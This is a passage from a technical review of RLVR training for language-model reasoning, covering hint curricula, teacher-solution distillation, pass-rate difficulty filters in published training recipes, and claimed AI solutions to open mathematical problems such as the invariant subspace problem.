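Zhu and Han describe this as a sixteenfold reduction in data. It did not reduce compute, because both runs sampled the same number of rollouts. The hinted run used each problem about 1,200 times, compared with 77 in the other run.

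Ordinary GRPO produced about three-quarters of the gain on the 22 new problems, without hints or any special attention to unsolved problems. The remaining lead of about 8 points amounts to fewer than two problems. The hinted curricula improved pass@k on AIME at every k up to 256, which is better evidence that they expanded the model's reasoning abilities. The main comparison has no run in which the model imitates the 128 teacher solutions without reinforcement learning, so it cannot separate the teacher's contribution from the effect of practice with gradually removed hints.

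Other methods also provide help only after the model fails. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) begins training with one unaided pass through the problems, then reveals the first part of the reference solution for those still unsolved. Its simplest version accepts a hinted attempt only if it scores higher than every unaided one. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model uses the reference solution and one failed attempt to write a hint that addresses the mistake. Training rewards hints that produce mixed groups and whose benefits seem likely to last without the hint.

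*When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) provides more direct help by having a teacher with access to extra guidance help write the solution. Average pass@16 was 8.8 points higher than with GRPO for a 4B model and 10.8 points higher for an 8B model. However, the 8B model only matched the best competing method, and 16 attempts are too few to tell whether training created new abilities or made the model produce solutions more often that were previously rare.

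### Training on complete teacher solutions

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined complete solutions with RLVR. They sampled up to 256 attempts at each training problem, repeated this with three random seeds, and averaged the position of the first correct attempt. This gave five levels:

| Level | Average position of the first success |
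|---|---|
| Easy | 1 |
| Medium | 2–8 |
| Hard | 9–32 |
| Frontier | 33–256 |
| Beyond | No success within 256 |

In each round, after the problems were sorted, a teacher model wrote solutions to a few Frontier and Beyond problems, and the student trained briefly on them with supervised learning. The student then trained with GRPO on a chosen range of levels, such as Medium to Beyond. Across five models, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was 9.8 points higher after three rounds than in the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

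The method description specifies 20 teacher solutions per round, ten from each of the two hardest levels. The actual runs used 20 to 43 per round, for a total of 60 to 103 per model. This is still far fewer than ordinary distillation uses.

The individual problems give stronger evidence than the average, because the average gives each 30-problem AIME exam as much weight as the 500 problems in MATH-500. Before training, there were 538 cases across the five models in which a model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these, but 350 cases were unsolved in total, so the models must have failed in 38 cases that they had solved before. Gains outnumbered losses by about six to one, far more than chance would explain, so the models did produce accepted answers to more problems after training.

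It is less certain whether they reasoned better. One of the base models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, yet it solved only 15% of MATH-500 on the first attempt, compared with 50% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Token limits or answer formatting may have hidden much of its ability. The teacher solutions put the final answer in a box, so even a few could have taught a model to present answers it could already find. The paper's first-attempt scores are also inconsistent. The trained Qwen2.5-7B scores 63.9% on MATH-500 in the main table but 46.1% in an appendix.

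Cai and colleagues compare only the base model, ordinary RLVR and the full method. They report no run that uses teacher solutions without RLVR, and none that uses teacher solutions to randomly chosen problems. These comparisons therefore can't separate how much the teacher, the choice of problems and the reinforcement learning each contributed to the 9.8-point gain. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR beat the full method at 256 attempts on two of the three benchmarks.

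Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, ran some of the missing controls for a similar method, ReLIFT. ReLIFT trains a model with GRPO and sets aside each problem on which all eight attempts fail, along with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1. Once enough of these accumulate, the model does one step of supervised training on them, and the process repeats. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average single-attempt accuracy on six benchmarks and the GPU hours used for the training itself.

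| Training | Accuracy | GPU hours | Teacher solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | – | 0 |
| RLVR only | 46.9% | 320 | 0 |
| Supervised only | 49.0% | 64 | 46,000 |
| Supervised, then RLVR | 50.8% | 508 | 8,640 |
| ReLIFT | 52.6% | 416 | 8,640 |

Supervised training on the teacher's solutions alone achieved 17.6 of ReLIFT's 21.2 points of improvement in less than a sixth of the training time. On AIME 2025, it scored higher than ReLIFT, by 25.5% to 22.9%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from the teacher, and Ma and colleagues accept that, judged by these experiments alone, ReLIFT is a form of distillation. Reinforcement learning made the solutions shorter and reduced the number of teacher solutions needed. The comparison is not exact, because the supervised-only run used more than five times as many teacher solutions as ReLIFT.

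The choice of problems also affected accuracy, which was lower when Ma and colleagues used teacher solutions to random problems that the model could already solve. In a separate comparison, supervised training made more of the zero-success problems solvable than RLVR did, but it also made the model fail some problems it had solved before. ReLIFT's main results cover only single attempts, so they don't test whether the method expands the range of problems the model can solve.

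### When unsolved problems are worth the compute

A 20–80% filter applied before training would have excluded all of the hard graphs, the HAS problems and the 128 problems in the hint experiment. It would also have removed nearly all the problems that Cai and colleagues label Hard, Frontier or Beyond, since a model with a 20% pass rate on a problem needs five attempts on average to solve it. Those three levels made up 16% to 43% of the training problems for the three Qwen models.

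An online filter could readmit the hard graphs once their pass rate had risen through training on easier ones. If the training set contained only HAS problems, the filter would never admit them unless it measured the share of tests passed instead of complete solutions.

Leaving unsolved problems in an ordinary GRPO run wastes little compute when they are rare. In Zhu and Han's run, they took up about 7% of the rollouts, or 90,000 attempts, and most of these attempts taught the model nothing. Setting such problems aside and retesting them every ten passes would avoid about nine-tenths of them and still catch the problems that become solvable.

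Using more computation on unsolved problems makes sense when a method can produce the first correct solutions. Zhu and Han's hinted run is the clearest example, because it reached a higher average than GRPO with the same number of training rollouts. Finding the unsolved problems took 128,000 attempts, about a tenth of the 1.2 million used in training, and the teacher's solutions required additional computation. Cai and colleagues' sorting requires far more. For 1,948 training problems, it could take up to 1.5 million attempts per round, depending on whether sampling stops at the first success.

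Partial credit doesn't require a teacher, but training may take many steps to succeed. Sun and colleagues' runs took about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 GPUs, and a developer who stopped the HAS run after 400 steps would have concluded that it had failed. The PREPEND run looked similar early on and never succeeded. In such cases, the share of complete solutions is a better guide than the partial reward, because GRPO can reinforce complete solutions even when only a few attempts per thousand succeed.

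## Published training recipes and results from the largest systems

Lambert lists Seed-Thinking 1.5, Open Reasoner Zero, Phi-4, INTELLECT-2, MiMo and Skywork-OR1 among the models whose developers filtered data using some form of the 20–80% pass-rate band before training, and says other teams may have done so without reporting it. Recent technical reports describe more varied methods. Several teams set only an upper limit on the pass rate, and one chose problems its model had failed eight times in a row.

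### Documented recipes

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents its recipe in unusual detail. Before reinforcement learning, the developers sampled eight attempts at each problem from the 7B model they were about to train and removed the problems it solved at least six times. This step removed no problems for being too hard. During training, they filtered online much as DAPO does, so an unsolved problem stayed in the pool and contributed to training as soon as one attempt succeeded. However, the developers halved the number of problems in eight categories that were especially hard for the model.

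*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a filter that kept problems the model solved one to four times in five attempts, or once or twice for instruction-following tasks. The developers filtered in advance because DAPO's online method generates rollouts for groups that it then discards. With only five attempts, though, the filter has a 59% chance of removing a problem with a pass rate of 0.1.

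Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, program simulation and reading tables. To measure difficulty, they had a weak model and a strong model each attempt every candidate problem 16 times, and they dropped problems that the weak model solved at least 15 times. They did not go on to train either model.

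*P1-VL* (2026) describes a model for physics olympiad problems with images. Its developers used 72 attempts per problem, removed problems with pass rates above 70%, and lowered this limit as training went on.

| Recipe | Model that measures difficulty | Attempts per problem | Problems kept | Changes during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7B | The same model just before RLVR | 8 | At most 5 correct | Drops groups with identical rewards |
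| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | The same model just before RLVR | 5 | 1–4 correct (1–2 for instruction following) | Fixed in advance |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 30B Qwen3 model | 16 by each model | Weak model at most 14 correct; strong model at least 1, and no fewer than the weak one | Fixed in advance |
| *P1-VL* | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 72 | Pass rate up to 70% | Upper limit falls |

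*GLM-4.5* (2025) describes a 355-billion-parameter model trained partly on problems with pass rates much further below the usual band. The second of its two training stages uses only problems with no success in 8 attempts but at least one in 512. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 meets this condition about 92% of the time, whereas a 20–80% filter with 16 attempts would almost never keep it.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), which covers models that carry out tasks with tools, also keeps unsolved tasks in its training set. It samples 5,000 tasks evenly across pass rates from 0% to 80%, measured on the model after supervised training. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) rates each problem's difficulty by combining pass rates from several existing models, or from earlier training checkpoints, with ratings by human experts. It then updates each rating with the results of new rollouts.

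### Wrong reference answers and computing costs

Developers also filter by pass rate to find faulty problems. Cheng and colleagues dropped every problem that the strong model failed 16 times, because such problems often have a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question, or require outside tools. They also dropped problems that the weak model solved more often than the strong one. In the cases they examined, the reference answer was often wrong, and they suspect that the weak model had memorised the error during earlier training.

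Both rules also remove valid problems. At 95% confidence, a problem with no successes in 16 attempts could have a pass rate as high as 17%. If both models solve a problem half the time, the weak one will score higher by luck 43% of the time.

The rules were stricter in two subjects. In science, where a small language model graded the answers and made more mistakes, the researchers kept a problem only if the strong model solved it at least 50 percentage points more often than the weak one. Together with the general rules, this cut the science problems from 31,700 to 3,600. In mathematics, the researchers also removed problems that the strong model solved at least 75% of the time if its lead over the weak model was small. The number of mathematics problems fell from 118,200 to 54,400.

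Faulty problems are more common among unsolved problems than in the whole dataset. Suppose 2% of problems have a wrong answer key and the model never matches it. If the model fails every attempt on 10% of all problems, a fifth of those unsolved problems have wrong keys. This is why GLM-4.5's developers restricted their very hard stage to problems with verified answers. P1-VL's developers also note that a problem with a pass rate of zero may be very hard or malformed.

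Developers have another reason to filter in advance, because rollouts take a lot of compute. For Olmo 3, generating rollouts took about five times as much compute as updating the model at 32B, and about 14 times as much at 7B. A typical training step lasted 1,000 seconds, of which the update took 125. Because compute and time were limited, the developers started the 32B run from the problems they had filtered with the 7B model. Many of these were probably easier for the larger model, so the developers relied on the online filter to remove groups in which every rollout was correct.

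Measuring difficulty takes compute too, but developers can stop early. To confirm that a problem has between 1 and 15 successes in 16 attempts, as in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, they need only one success and one failure. This takes an average of three attempts at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 11 at 0.05, so the saving is smallest on hard problems.

### Which choices developers tested

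Olmo 3's developers write that their reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive for them to test every choice of data and algorithm. They tried individual datasets in runs of 500 to 1,000 steps and tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics. They present the 62.5% limit as a way to use samples efficiently rather than as one that outperformed others in tests. The developers of Motif and P1-VL also justify the limits in their recipes mainly as ways to avoid wasting computation.

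GLM-4.5's developers tested their very hard second stage on a smaller experimental model. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising after the switch to very hard problems but levelled off in a run that stayed with moderate ones. This is evidence against a 20% lower limit, at least late in training.

They write that the curriculum takes the model past its "performance ceiling", meaning the level where average accuracy stopped improving, not a limit on which problems the model can solve. Every problem in the second stage had at least one success in 512 attempts, so making those successes more frequent is sharpening at that sampling budget.

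Cheng and colleagues compared training Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on filtered and unfiltered mathematics problems. The table gives the best accuracy during each run, in percent.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AMC | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
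| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

The filtered run did better on all three mathematics tests but solved about 15 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems. Its accuracy collapsed on HumanEval after roughly 100 steps and on HiTab after roughly 150. Evaluating a filter only on the subject it selects from can therefore miss a substantial loss in other subjects. The mathematics gains also may not come from selecting for difficulty alone, because the filter removed suspected wrong answers along with easy problems.

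*QUBRIC* (2026) compares three difficulty bands on a 32B model. Its tasks have no single correct answer, so the reward comes from grading each response against a list of criteria.

| Pass rates kept | Training examples | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
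| 20–50% | 8,000 | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 42.9 |

The developers had chosen the 20–50% band partly because it had enough examples to fill their training budget. It scored best on two of the three tests, but the hardest band had fewer than half as many examples, which may explain its lower scores. The other two bands had similar amounts of data, and neither was better on every test.

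These comparisons measured the quality of single responses or average accuracy. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) also tests models at 256 attempts per problem (pass@256). The researchers divided the training problems into easy, medium and hard by the base model's accuracy and trained a model on each set with groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts. On easy problems, larger groups raised average accuracy slightly but lowered pass@256. On hard problems, larger groups consistently raised pass@256.

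This agrees with Yuan and colleagues' finding that updates on mostly solved problems can make the model lose other solutions. It also suggests that developers should set the difficulty band and group size together. But improvement with larger groups is not enough to show expansion, because the model can still solve fewer problems than its base model.

### Larger models and longer runs

Most of the controlled experiments on new abilities used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and fairly short runs. Cheng and colleagues tested whether model size matters by training Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the full Guru collection. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, but the 32B base model did not within the range they sampled.

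They suggest that a stronger base model may find new lines of reasoning more easily during training. But Yue and colleagues found that DAPO's lead on the same exam disappeared at large k, even though DAPO started from the same 32B base model, so size doesn't fully explain the results.

The two Guru runs also differed in length. The 7B model went through the problems three times (about 540 steps) and the 32B model twice (about 360 steps). If repeated passes make a model lose solutions, the 32B model had less opportunity to lose them.

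Sampling settings could also matter. In their standard tests, Cheng and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability, while Yue and colleagues used 95%. The lower cutoff can rule out more solutions entirely. When Cheng and colleagues raised the cutoff or the temperature, pass@k improved at large k.

In Zebra Puzzles, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Both trained models solved more of these puzzles than their base models did within the range of attempts tested. The 7B model levelled off near 32 attempts, while the 32B model continued to improve. Guru's training data included Zebra Puzzles, and the researchers generated new ones for the test.

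This looks like expansion, but part of the gain may come from learning to format answers. Other RLVR models trained from the same two base models scored between 0.07% and 1.2% on these puzzles, even with partial credit. Random guesses in a readable format would probably score higher, so those models may have failed mainly because they didn't write a readable grid. Counting how many of the base models' responses contained a readable grid would help show how much of the gain came from formatting.

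Cheng and colleagues found a similar difference between subjects. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only when trained on problems from the same subject. They take this as a sign that RLVR teaches new skills in subjects that are rare in pretraining data. However, a subject may also need its own training problems because the model must learn an unfamiliar answer format or make a rare skill more reliable.

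The Guru runs were short compared with the longest documented ones. Each took about three days on 160 GPUs, or 11,500 GPU hours. According to Lambert, the run that produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B lasted nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs, almost 13 times as many GPU hours.

A longer run could improve or worsen the results. ProRL's gains on puzzles suggest that extra training helps when a model still has new solutions to find, while the model in Yuan and colleagues' run lost solutions as it kept training on the same problems. A run on a large and varied collection might last for weeks with few repetitions, so GPU hours are a poor predictor of overtraining.

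### Open mathematical problems

Frontier systems now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A recent example is the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. In finite dimensions the answer is yes, because every complex linear map has an eigenvector and maps the line through that vector into itself.

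On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no in infinite dimensions. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), the paper constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace as the limit of operators built from ever larger finite-dimensional blocks. Three proof-checking programs accepted the formal version of the proof in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), which also confirmed that the formal statement matches the Hilbert-space problem.

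The system could not have memorised this proof, since nobody had found one before. On November 5, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a less demanding version of the question. Claude built on that construction by linking copies of the same block through small perturbations, where OpenAI had kept the blocks separate. An internal research model had the proof by November 14. Composition is the closest of the four meanings of "new ability", although deciding to link the blocks was part of the discovery.

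In an earlier case, Anthropic (2026) reported in August 2026 that an unreleased version of Claude had raised, from 41.6% to 67.2%, the best known lower bound for the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. Here too, the model drew on decades of earlier results.

Both results show that language models can do more than repeat solutions from their training data. The ceiling claim is narrower because it concerns only what reinforcement learning adds to a particular base model. A finished system's abilities also come from pretraining, supervised training, tools and the time it has to work, and any of these could have supplied a necessary part of the proof. Reinforcement learning could still have been decisive even if it only made individual steps more reliable, because such gains multiply over a long solution.

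To attribute the counterexample to reinforcement learning, researchers would have to compare the model with its version from just before that stage. Both versions would need the same papers, tools, working time and number of attempts. The earlier version would also need enough practice with tools to use them properly, or its failures might be due to poor tool use rather than weak mathematics. It would also have to predate December 2026, because a newer base model could have been trained on the published proof.

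Claude worked on the problem for at least nine days, so even 256 attempts of that length would take more than six years of total running time, though many could run in parallel. If the base model would succeed once in a million such attempts, the ceiling claim would still be true in its strictest form, but finding that success would take about 25,000 years of total running time.

A test that takes less compute would be to give the earlier model OpenAI's construction and the idea of linking the blocks, then see whether it could finish the proof. Success would suggest that the earlier model already had the technical skill and that any gain from reinforcement learning lay in finding the idea. Researchers could also compare the two versions on many smaller unsolved problems with formal statements. A proof checker would eliminate the lucky answers that complicate pass@k on AIME, and researchers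 would not have to judge the training method by one famous success.
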